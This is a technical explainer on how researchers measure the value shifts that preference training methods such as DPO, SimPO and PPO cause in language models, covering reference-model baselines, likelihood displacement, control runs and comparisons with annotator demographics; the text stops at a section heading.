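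If "good" means vegetarian and the rule is absolute, the posterior is the same as in the earlier case, where the vegetarian's statement only removed chicken from the dinner table. Excluding meat gives no reason to prefer one vegetarian dish over another, so the choice among them depends entirely on the prior. Likewise, any leaning in the reference model survives preference training unless the reward counteracts it.

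In the Bayesian reading, β also sets how many times the evidence is counted. Since exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, a β of 0.1 has the effect of counting the same evidence ten times. But developers can't determine the right count from this reading, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on such settings. The evidence may also be unreliable. In two RLHF studies they cite, annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

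### Reading a reward from the log ratio

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from the rearranged formula above, in which the reward equals β log(π*/π_ref) plus β log Z, and combines it with a standard model of choice, the Bradley-Terry model. According to that model, the probability that people choose answer y⁺ over y⁻ is σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z cancels, leaving

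P(y⁺ chosen over y⁻) = σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

DPO adjusts π to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula. The quantity β log(π/π_ref), called the implicit reward, compares each answer's probability after training with its probability under the reference model, so it looks like a ready-made measure of the preference data's effect.

The difference between the log ratios of two answers to the same prompt gives the difference in their rewards, divided by β, but a single log ratio does not give an answer's reward. In the example with two reference models, the log ratio for stew is log(0.80/0.50) = 0.47 with one and log(0.174/0.05) = 1.25 with the other. For the remaining dishes it is −0.92 and −0.14. The difference between stew and the rest is 1.39 in both cases. The individual log ratios differ because each includes a log Z term that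 varies with the prompt and the reference model, so log ratios from different prompts or reference models are not directly comparable.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, derive what the optimum implies for a pair of answers:

π*(y⁺)/π*(y⁻) = π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻) × [P(y⁺ chosen)/P(y⁻ chosen)]^(1/β)

Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer stew to chicken, and that the reference model suggests stew a quarter as often as chicken, as in the dinner table. With β = 1, training raises the ratio of stew to chicken from 0.25 to 0.58, so the model still suggests chicken more often. With β = 0.1, the trained model suggests stew about 1,200 times as often as chicken, even though only 70% of annotators prefer it.

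### Does the log ratio measure a change in preferences?

Real training usually stops short of this optimum, which Kim and colleagues attribute to limited model capacity and imperfect optimization. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) show the size of the gap in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 pairs of answers judged by GPT-4. On pairs held back from training, they checked how often the chosen answer had the higher implicit reward and how often it had the higher probability. The table gives results for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The last column is the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares its answers with GPT-4's, with a correction for length.

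| β | Chosen answer has higher implicit reward | Chosen answer has higher probability | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

At β = 0.1, a value that two well-known earlier projects used, the implicit reward is higher for the chosen answer in almost three quarters of pairs, but the model gives that answer the higher probability in only half. The two measures differ because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model's. If training raises stew from 10 to 20 per cent while chicken stays at 40, the implicit reward is higher for stew, but users still get chicken twice as often. Length may explain part of the mismatch, since an answer with more tokens tends to have a lower probability.

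A smaller β made the probabilities agree more closely with the choices but eventually made the answers worse. At a β of 0.005, the Mistral model's score dropped and Tulu 2 stopped producing usable text. Liu and colleagues found that a small β leads to extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens, especially the one that ends an answer. As this token became less likely, answers grew longer. A comparison with the reference model would therefore include a change in length as well as any change in content.

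#### Preferred answers can become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while both answers lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". They demonstrated it by training models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

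Their explanation is that "No" and "Never" have similar representations inside the model, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Training moves the model along the difference between the two representations, which excludes most of what they share, including their negative meaning. What remains may point towards an unrelated or opposite word. The problem can also arise with full answers. When the researchers used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a test of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented the drop.

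Displacement can also be harmless. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words whose probability rose most included lowercase "yes". As with the album recommendations, the size of the shift depends on which answers the researcher counts as the same.

Later work confirms that a large gap between chosen and rejected answers can hide other changes in the model's probabilities. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a small model, and measured changes in log probability from the SFT model. DPO widened the gap by 14.45, but it lowered the chosen answers by 11.90, the rejected ones by 26.35 and unrelated ones by 27.55. A fall of 11.90 makes an exact text about 150,000 times less likely, although over an answer of 100 tokens that is only about 11% per token. Their own method, which weakens the push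 against rejected answers that are already improbable, produced a smaller gap of 8.48 to 8.90 but slightly raised the probability of the chosen answers. Someone who reported only the gap would conclude that DPO had raised the probability of the chosen answers more than the new method did, when DPO had lowered it.

#### A wider gap, often in the same order

Even a gap that widens for the right reason may not change which answer a model favours. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, studied this using machine translations corrected by human editors, treating each correction as a preference for the edited version over the original. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, with SFT on the edited versions, with IPO, or with both. IPO is a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap rather than an ever larger one. The table shows English-to-German results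 on test data. The gap is the edited version's average log probability per token minus the machine version's.

| Training | Average gap | Pairs in which the edited version is more probable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | 57.8% |
| SFT | 0.073 | 61.7% |
| IPO | 0.134 | 68.3% |
| SFT, then IPO | 0.157 | 69.9% |

The average gap more than tripled, but the share of pairs in the right order rose by only 12 percentage points. Berger and colleagues note that log probabilities can change while the model's preferences stay the same, because the gap may widen in pairs the model already ordered correctly. In English to Russian, IPO widened the gap from 0.161 to 0.217, while the share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 59.5% to 62.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Since the same pairs appear before and after training, counting the pairs that switched order would be a more sensitive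 test than comparing the two percentages.

The Russian results also show how a weak baseline can mislead. Before training, Tower-Base often translated the instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. After SFT, the edited and machine versions both became much more likely, even though the model had never seen the machine versions in training, and the gap between the two narrowed slightly. Much of the change from the baseline came from learning the task, and measuring only the log ratio of the edited version would have attributed that change to the editors' preferences.

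### Changing the reference model

Developers can also choose a reference model that differs from the starting model. When Liu and colleagues used the more capable Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference for the same Mistral model, its best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25. With the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference, it fell from 16.25 to 15.37. For Tulu 2, the Llama reference raised the best score from 10.46 to 11.17, and the Mistral reference lowered it to 7.85, less than before any preference training. Tulu 2 derives from an earlier Llama model, so the researchers suspect that a reference model helps only if it is similar to the model in training, though four pairings are not much evidence for this.

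The preference data may also account for little of the improvement. The new reference model scored 20.55, slightly more than the model trained with it. Even with β = 10, the Mistral model reached 18.74, up from 7.57 before training. Under Kim and colleagues' formula, preferences have little influence when β is this large, because a 70% majority would change the ratio between two answers' probabilities by only about 9%. The trained model probably learned mostly to imitate the reference model.

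Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, show that the reference model also affects how much each choice in the data counts. DPO gives a pair of answers the weight

λ = σ( β log[π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)] − β log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] )

If the model in training starts as a copy of the reference model, the two logarithms are equal and every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. A reference model that already favours the chosen answer gives the pair more weight. Pan and his co-authors therefore train a model once, then train the original model again on the same data, using the first trained model as the reference. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.3 to 39.3, whereas training for twice as long with the usual reference gave 35.2.

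The average gain on this test across their experiments was 2.5 points. For comparison, when they split UltraFeedback randomly in half and trained a different model with ordinary DPO on each half, the scores were 11.6 and 13.9, a difference of 2.3 points. They also tuned β and the learning rate separately for each method, so the reference model was not always the only difference. The gains are fairly consistent across models, but any single one could be due to chance or tuning.

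When the reference model differs from the model that training started from, it is the wrong baseline for measuring what training changed. The log ratio between the trained model and the reference is already different from zero before the first training step, and in Pre-DPO the reference model has itself learned from the preference data. Some methods also update the reference model during training, so the final log ratio covers only the change since the last update. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a comparison in which updating the reference worked better than keeping it fixed. In all these cases, researchers should compare the trained model with the one that training started from.

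### Methods without a reference model

Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model from the objective. It uses the average log probability per token as the reward and requires the chosen answer to beat the rejected one by a margin γ. As Pan and colleagues write it, the quantity that training tries to make large is

(β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻) − γ

where |y| is the length of the answer. Nothing here refers to another model, but the training still has to start from one. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, SimPO and DPO started from the same models, so the same baseline serves for both. From a starting score of 6.1 on AlpacaEval 2, a version of Llama-3.2-3B reached 13.1 with SimPO and 10.5 with DPO. The Instruct version, which started at 19.0, reached 33.8 and 36.3. Comparing each result with the starting model shows what the method and the data did together,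 whether or not the objective contained a reference model.

Leaving out the reference model changes what the optimum depends on. Liu and colleagues analysed a simpler objective than SimPO, with the log probability of the whole answer as the reward and no margin. They proved that it is equivalent to maximizing the average reward plus β times the entropy of the output. For a fixed menu of dishes, this is the same as using a reference model that gives every dish the same probability. If there are four dishes and the reward again multiplies the odds of stew by four, the probability of stew at the optimum is 0.57, wherever the model started. A model that began at 0.50 would have moved by 0.07 and one that began at 0.05 by 0.52, and this difference would come entirely from their starting points.

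In practice, training doesn't get that far, and the starting model still shapes the answers. Even so, the simpler objective let the Mistral model drift further in length, with answers on average twice as long as the DPO model's. It scored 12.84, against 16.25 for the DPO model. The starting model in these comparisons has usually been through SFT already, so the comparisons don't measure any change that SFT made to the values it expresses.

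## Which stage of training counts as the model before preferences

Researchers might choose the base model over the SFT model as the baseline if SFT has already changed the values the model expresses. The comparison then includes the effects of SFT and any other intermediate training, as well as those of the preference data. A third option is a matched control run, in which researchers train the same starting model again on the same prompts and answers but omit or scramble the information about which answers people preferred.

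Suppose that a finished model suggests lentil stew in 40 per cent of its answers. The table gives invented shares for the three baselines.

| Baseline | Share of stew | Shift to 40% | What the shift includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 30 points | Learning to act as an assistant, the example answers in SFT, preference optimization, and often a change of prompt |
| SFT model | 20% | 20 points | Everything that happened in preference optimization, including exposure to new prompts and answers |
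| Matched control run | 28% | 12 points | What depends on people's choices between the answers |

A developer who wants to know how the preference stage changed a product needs the full 20-point change. Only 12 of those points come from people's choices, and the other 8 would have appeared even if the choices had been scrambled.

### Base models do not always answer

In Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, GPT-4 rated answers to controversial questions for helpfulness on a five-point scale. The Llama 2 base model averaged 2.21 and its chat version 4.78, so much of the difference between the two was in how well they answered. A prompt with three example questions and answers raised the base model to 4.00. However, the prompt also introduced some of the values that a base model is supposed to lack, because it told the model to be helpful, respectful and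 honest, and one example showed an assistant refusing to help torture a friend.

Poor answers can also hide a bias. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that base models from three families scored around zero on political bias, while their instruction-tuned versions scored significantly further left. Tuning may have introduced the bias, but *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) points out that base models often write incoherent text or ignore instructions, which may weaken the measured bias. If half of a base model's outputs are irrelevant to the question and score zero on average, a model with a real lean of 20 points would score 10, while a tuned model with the same lean would score 20.

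A base model may have learned from data that the comparison is supposed to exclude. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that questions people ask chatbots can end up in later models' training data. It calls contamination of base models a substantial confounding variable in early reinforcement learning work on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that even random rewards improved Qwen's benchmark scores but not Llama's, and attributes this to leaked data.

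Many developers don't disclose their pretraining data, so it is hard to tell whether their base models have seen many conversations with assistants. If they have, the base models already reflect other developers' preference data, and using them as baselines will understate the total effect of such data.

### Following values through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the values that models expressed at many points during training. They trained four base models, two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with SFT and then preference optimization. They tested the models on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and climate change. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries.

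At each point, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o classified each answer's stance as support, neutral or oppose, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave each stance. They define drift magnitude as the change in a stance's average probability from the start to the end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps that pass before that probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

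GPT-4o had no option for off-topic answers. Its instructions defined neutral as neither supporting nor opposing the topic, or avoiding a stance. If a base model responded to a question about immigration with a list of further questions, GPT-4o would probably have called it neutral. To encourage answers, the researchers added "Response:" to the base models' prompts, so base and tuned models received different wording. The researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of 100 examples, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with it on 93% of 25,000. Such checks can't reveal whether off-topic answers were labelled neutral if every judge chooses from the same three options.

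#### What SFT changed

The researchers used two SFT datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written mostly by a language model. Training the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15 and of a neutral answer by 0.01.

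The difference matches the data. Among examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% resembled refusals and the rest were balanced.

Misclassified off-topic answers don't easily explain these results. They would have made the base model look too neutral, which would hide part of the rise in neutrality with WildChat. With Alpaca, support grew at the expense of opposition, which must have fallen by about 0.16.

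Like the base model, the SFT model has values, and they depend on whose example answers it learned from. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 6.28 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a version from each training stage. The ratio in the DPO data was 4.46 to one. Most documents in both datasets leaned neither way.

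#### What preference optimization changed

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their SFT models on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO and SimPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers use for RLHF. The table shows their results for UltraFeedback.

| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Drift time for support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
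| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 | 0.21 |
| | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 | 0.28 |
| | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Climate change | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 | 0.42 |

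They conclude that preference optimization causes minimal or no value drift. Several of the changes are small, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18, both more than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration after SFT on Alpaca. The short drift times show only how early the changes happened, not how large they were.

With 50 questions per topic, the standard error of a drift is about 0.10 if stances differ as much as possible between questions and the two measurements are unrelated. A drift of 0.05 may therefore be chance, but 0.27 probably isn't. Neutral answers also became less common in all nine comparisons. Answer length could explain some of this decline. The researchers cut answers off at 256 tokens, and preference optimization often makes answers longer, so a balanced answer may have been cut off before it presented the other side.

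#### Preferences with a deliberate gap in values

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the drifts were small because of the data. In most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs, the chosen and rejected answers took similar stances. They therefore had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answers as preferred in one version of this dataset and the opposing answers in the other. The table shows the average drift in the preferred stance over the 11 topics, calculated from their detailed results.

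| Starting model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, SFT on WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 4B, SFT on WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3B or Qwen 4B, SFT on Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

Preference optimization can change values when the data differs in values. In the Llama model trained on WildChat, DPO raised support for abortion by 0.84 with one set of labels and opposition by 0.90 with the other. Both sets rewarded answers that took a side, and neutral answers fell by about 0.85 in both cases.

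The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute SimPO's smaller drifts to its margin, because training has little effect on a pair once the chosen answer is far enough ahead. But they trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times as high as SimPO's, which could also explain the difference. They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT, yet after SFT on Alpaca, PPO moved answers towards opposition more than DPO did. Those figures need checking, though. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes but different drift times for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so one set of magnitudes is probably a copying error.

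The synthetic data also makes UltraFeedback's 0.27 increase in support for climate action more puzzling. SimPO raised support by only 0.07 to 0.24 with synthetic data written to favour it. One possible reason is that SFT on WildChat teaches a model to avoid many questions, while UltraFeedback rewards helpful answers. A model that stops avoiding questions about climate change may mostly express support, even if the preference pairs rarely differ in stance.

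#### Which stage matters in other models

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, but they caution against extending this to other model families. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports a counterexample in Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, whose bias towards harmless options stayed flat from the base model through SFT and jumped at DPO. Olmo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model, went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. The DPO data for Instruct paired chat answers, while the data for Think paired outputs from a strong and a weak model on reasoning tasks.

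Change can also build up over several stages. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the base version of Olmo-3-7B already showed some bias. SFT roughly doubled the measured proportion to 35.8%, DPO raised it to 46.2%, and further reinforcement learning raised it to 51.5%. A comparison that started from the SFT model would leave out the bias already present in the base model and the increase from SFT.

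### Lost views or merged answers

Assistants usually give less varied answers than their base models, which could mean that training has removed some views. Lake and colleagues propose a more benign explanation. If a base model names one of four dishes in each answer and the assistant lists all four every time, the assistant's answers vary less although no dish has disappeared.

They tested this on 434 controversial questions, sampling five answers to each from every model. The chat model's answers to the same question had an average word overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model, but they were also about 11 times as long. GPT-4 classified each answer as yes, no, both or other. The "other" category was for off-topic answers, which Bhatia and colleagues had no category for. Most base model answers took one side, while most chat model answers presented both.

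In a second set of 50 open-ended questions, Lake and colleagues looked for information that appeared in the base model's answers but not in the chat model's. Base model answers with a lot of this information tended to be unhelpful. They therefore attribute most of the lost variety to the removal of poor answers and the merging of good ones.

Merging answers still loses their proportions. If 80% of base answers say yes and 20% say no, an assistant that always presents both sides no longer shows which answer was more common. The experiments were also limited to English questions and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Because Llama 2 Chat had been through both SFT and preference optimization, the experiments can't show which stage caused the merging.

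Lake and colleagues also tried to make the base model imitate the chat model by giving it examples and a summary of the chat model's answer. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts had an average overlap of 0.33 with the chat answer, almost the same as the 0.34 between two chat answers. The base model can therefore produce answers like the chat model's, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would do so without the examples and summary.

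*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures the loss of diversity at each stage in 7B versions of Olmo 3. It uses embeddings to calculate how much a model's 16 answers to each prompt differ in meaning, across 15 tasks. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
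|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's answers had little variety left after SFT, so using the SFT models as baselines makes DPO appear to narrow Instruct's answers much more than Think's. The figure for Instruct's SFT also needs careful interpretation, because its developers started from the Think SFT model, not the base model. This second round of SFT recovered some of the diversity that the first had removed.

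On questions from PRISM, the final Think model had lost 78% of the base model's diversity, though its answers still often contradicted each other. The Instruct model's answers contradicted each other less, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a narrowing of its stances. Merging opposing views within each answer could also reduce contradictions, since two answers that each present both sides have little to disagree about.

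A model's output can become less diverse because it gives fewer wrong answers or because its correct answers become more alike. In a test of following instructions, 83.4% of the drop in diversity remained when only correct answers were counted, compared with 38% in a programming test. The loss of wrong answers therefore explains much more of the drop in the programming test. Questions about values have no agreed set of correct answers, so this calculation can't be made for them.

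### Control runs that isolate the preference signal

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, used control runs to study why preference training can make a model's answers less like people's. They trained Qwen and Llama models on questions from online forums where people had both written the answers and voted on them. If sᵢ is the standardized preference score of answer yᵢ, its weight in training is

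q(yᵢ) = exp(λsᵢ) / Σ exp(λsⱼ)

where the sum runs over all answers to the same question. At λ = 0, every answer has the same weight, which provides the control. Positive values favour preferred answers, and negative values favour the others. For three answers with evenly spaced scores, λ = 1 gives weights of about 72, 21 and 6 per cent.

Comparing the trained model with the equal-weight run isolates the effect of the weighting, while comparing it with the model before training gives the net effect, which includes learning from the human answers. Relative to equal weights, favouring preferred answers reduced the probability that the model gave to unseen human answers, but so did favouring the less preferred answers and assigning the same weights at random. The drop therefore came from weighting the answers unevenly, since weights of 72, 21 and 6 per cent are equally far from equal weights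 whichever answer gets the 72. Only the model's fit to people's preferences on new data depended on which answers were favoured. With the equal-weight control alone, the researchers could have mistaken the drop for an effect of the preferences.

DPO allows similar controls. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) defines a run that swaps the chosen and rejected answers in each of 5,000 pairs with 50% probability. Other runs reverse every label, train on the rejected answers alone, or apply DPO directly to the base model. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) combines DPO on normal and reversed labels with SFT on either the preferred or the dispreferred answers, to check that an effect comes from the direction of the preference. Shuffling also works for other training methods. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) uses it with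 a method that changes a model's internal representations, while keeping the optimization pressure the same.

In a control run with shuffled labels, the updates from the two possible labelings of a pair cancel on average at the start of DPO, so the run mainly shows how much a model changes without a consistent preference to learn. Comparing against this run doesn't separate values from style. If people tend to choose longer answers, training on the true labels favors length, unlike training on shuffled labels, so the measured effect still includes length.

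Training on the preferred answers alone shows how much a model can learn by imitating them. Any further difference between that model and one trained with DPO includes both the contrast with rejected answers and any effect of the change in training method. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) keeps the method fixed and varies the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, while holding the quality of the chosen answers constant.

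### Values inherited by reward models

Developers usually build the reward model for RLHF from a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward model keeps the language model's values. They used ten leading reward models to score single-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built from Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

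They found the same difference in the language models themselves, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two models, they treated the log ratio of their probabilities for a word as a reward, as DPO does. The raw ratios were often largest for words that neither model was likely to produce, so they multiplied each ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then ranked highest for Llama relative to Gemma, and "Love" ranked highest for Gemma relative to Llama, apart from a formatting symbol.

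Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between them narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped closing. Experiments with a second dataset suggested that closing it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that many did not close the gap between a reward model built from Qwen and either of the others.

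Two developers could start from the same SFT model, use the same preference data, and still train assistants with different values because they built their reward models from different language models. If they compared either assistant with the SFT model, they would attribute the whole change to the preference data. A control run using a reward model trained on shuffled labels could help show how much of the change comes from values the reward model had before it was trained on preferences.

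## Whose views the default answers resemble

Researchers use two methods to find out whose views a finished model's default answers resemble. Comparing the model with its earlier versions doesn't show this, only how training changed its answers. Matching compares the default answers with those that groups of survey respondents, or of annotators who rate texts, gave to the same questions. The nearest-persona method adds different personas to the prompt, one at a time, and looks for the one that changes the default answers least. Studies of both kinds mostly group people by demographics such as race and age, again as a proxy for preferences.

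### Both methods on one comment

An example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* illustrates both methods. Four men and four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment that criticized men in politics for telling women what to do with their bodies. Llama 3.1 70B rated the same comment by default, then with a prompt describing the model as a man, and then with one describing it as a woman. The table shows the percentage of people who chose each rating and the probability the model assigned to it.

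| | 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 50 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Model, default | 0 | 7 | 40 | 52 | 1 |
| Model, man persona | 12 | 46 | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| Model, woman persona | 84 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Because ratings have an order, the study uses the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of steps that probability has to move:

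d(P, Q) = Σ |P(rating ≤ k) − Q(rating ≤ k)|

where k runs from 1 to 4. By default, the model gives 0, 7, 47 and 99 per cent of its probability to ratings of at most 1, 2, 3 and 4. The corresponding shares for the men are 0, 50, 100 and 100 per cent. The differences add up to 0.97 steps. For the women the total is 1.45 steps, so matching places the default closer to the men.

The nearest-persona method compares the model's default ratings with the ratings it gives under each persona, without using human ratings. The man persona moves the model's ratings 1.02 steps from the default and the woman persona moves them 2.27 steps, so the man persona is nearest.

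The methods agree here, but they could have disagreed. If the model had ignored the word "woman", the woman persona would not have changed the ratings and so would have been nearest to the default, even though the default would still have been closer to the men's ratings. A single comment is also weak evidence about either group. If one of the two women who gave the lowest rating had chosen 4 instead, the default would have been 0.70 steps from the women's ratings and closer to them than to the men's.

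### Matching defaults with annotators

The full study covers the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments, with 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 annotators. It tests 23 open-weight models (11 base and 12 instruction-tuned) from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. The researchers convert each distance into a similarity score, 1 − d/4, which runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the default's similarity score is 0.76 with the men and 0.64 with the women.

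On average across the three tasks, the default ratings were most similar to those of White annotators and annotators with a college degree. The similarity score was higher for White annotators than for Black annotators by an average of 0.089 in base models and 0.047 in instruction-tuned models. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about 19% of the probability by one step on the rating scale. The scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest.

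All 12 instruction-tuned models were closer to White than to Black annotators on politeness and intimacy, but only nine were on offensiveness. All 12 were closest to college-educated annotators on politeness, but on offensiveness nine were closest to those with a high school education or less. The "college-educated" default is an average across the three tasks, so it obscures the reversal on offensiveness.

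Part of the racial gap arises because some groups had fewer annotators per text, and small samples exaggerate distances. Suppose that half of a group would rate a text 2 and half would rate it 4, and that a model gives each rating a 50% probability. The measured similarity is 1 if many members of the group rate the text, but only 0.75 if one does. Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator. When the researchers repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group, most of the gaps in base models shrank substantially, and a few changed sign. The racial gap in instruction-tuned models also shrank, but it remained in every model. The researchers therefore trust the order of the groups in the instruction-tuned models, but not the size of the gaps.

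A general error can also look like a resemblance, because a model that underrates every email will tend to be closest to whichever group gives the lowest ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' default politeness ratings averaged 0.38, compared with 0.58 for people. Of the three racial groups in the study, Asian annotators gave the lowest ratings and Black annotators the highest. The models' low ratings may therefore explain why half of the instruction-tuned models were closest to Asian annotators on this task, and could account for part of the gap between White and Black annotators. Correcting each model's average rating before matching would show whether the model also agrees with a group about which emails are more polite.

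The researchers had to leave out Hispanic and non-binary annotators because there were too few of them to match, so the study can't show how closely the default answers resemble these groups' views.

Not every study finds the same lean. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three older models with annotators on four tasks and found no clear bias towards any gender, race or level of education. The probability that a model agreed with one group rather than another stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. The choice of model, the prompt and the difficulty of the task did predict how well the model agreed with the annotators.

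### How personas moved the ratings

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* also tested whether describing the model as a member of a group brought its ratings closer to that group's. In base models, similarity rose on average for every group. In instruction-tuned models, it rose for White annotators and men but fell for Asian annotators, women and Black annotators, with the largest drop, 0.033, for Black annotators. The drops were largest on offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. When the prompt instead had the model introduce itself to an interviewer as a member of the group, similarity fell for all 16 groups tested.

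The next table shows why. For each group, it lists two values: the group's mean rating minus the mean for all annotators, and the shift that the persona caused in instruction-tuned models. Both are measured on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Offensiveness, people | Offensiveness, persona | Politeness, people | Politeness, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
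| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

On offensiveness, the Black persona moved the ratings in the right direction but about 50% too far. The woman persona raised them by 0.039, although women rated the comments almost exactly like everyone else. On politeness, the Asian persona raised the ratings, while real Asian annotators gave lower ones. The researchers conclude that personas move models towards stereotypes of a group. Where a persona improved the match on politeness, it did so mainly by raising ratings that had been too low for everybody.

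The persona columns also allow a rough test of which group the default answers resemble, since the persona nearest the default should shift the answers least. Among the racial groups, the Asian persona caused the smallest shift on offensiveness and the Black persona the smallest on politeness. Yet on politeness, matching placed the defaults of all 12 instruction-tuned models closer to White annotators than to Black ones, so the two methods can rank the same groups very differently. The shifts are averages over models and texts, however, and opposite shifts may have cancelled out.

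### The nearest persona in written replies

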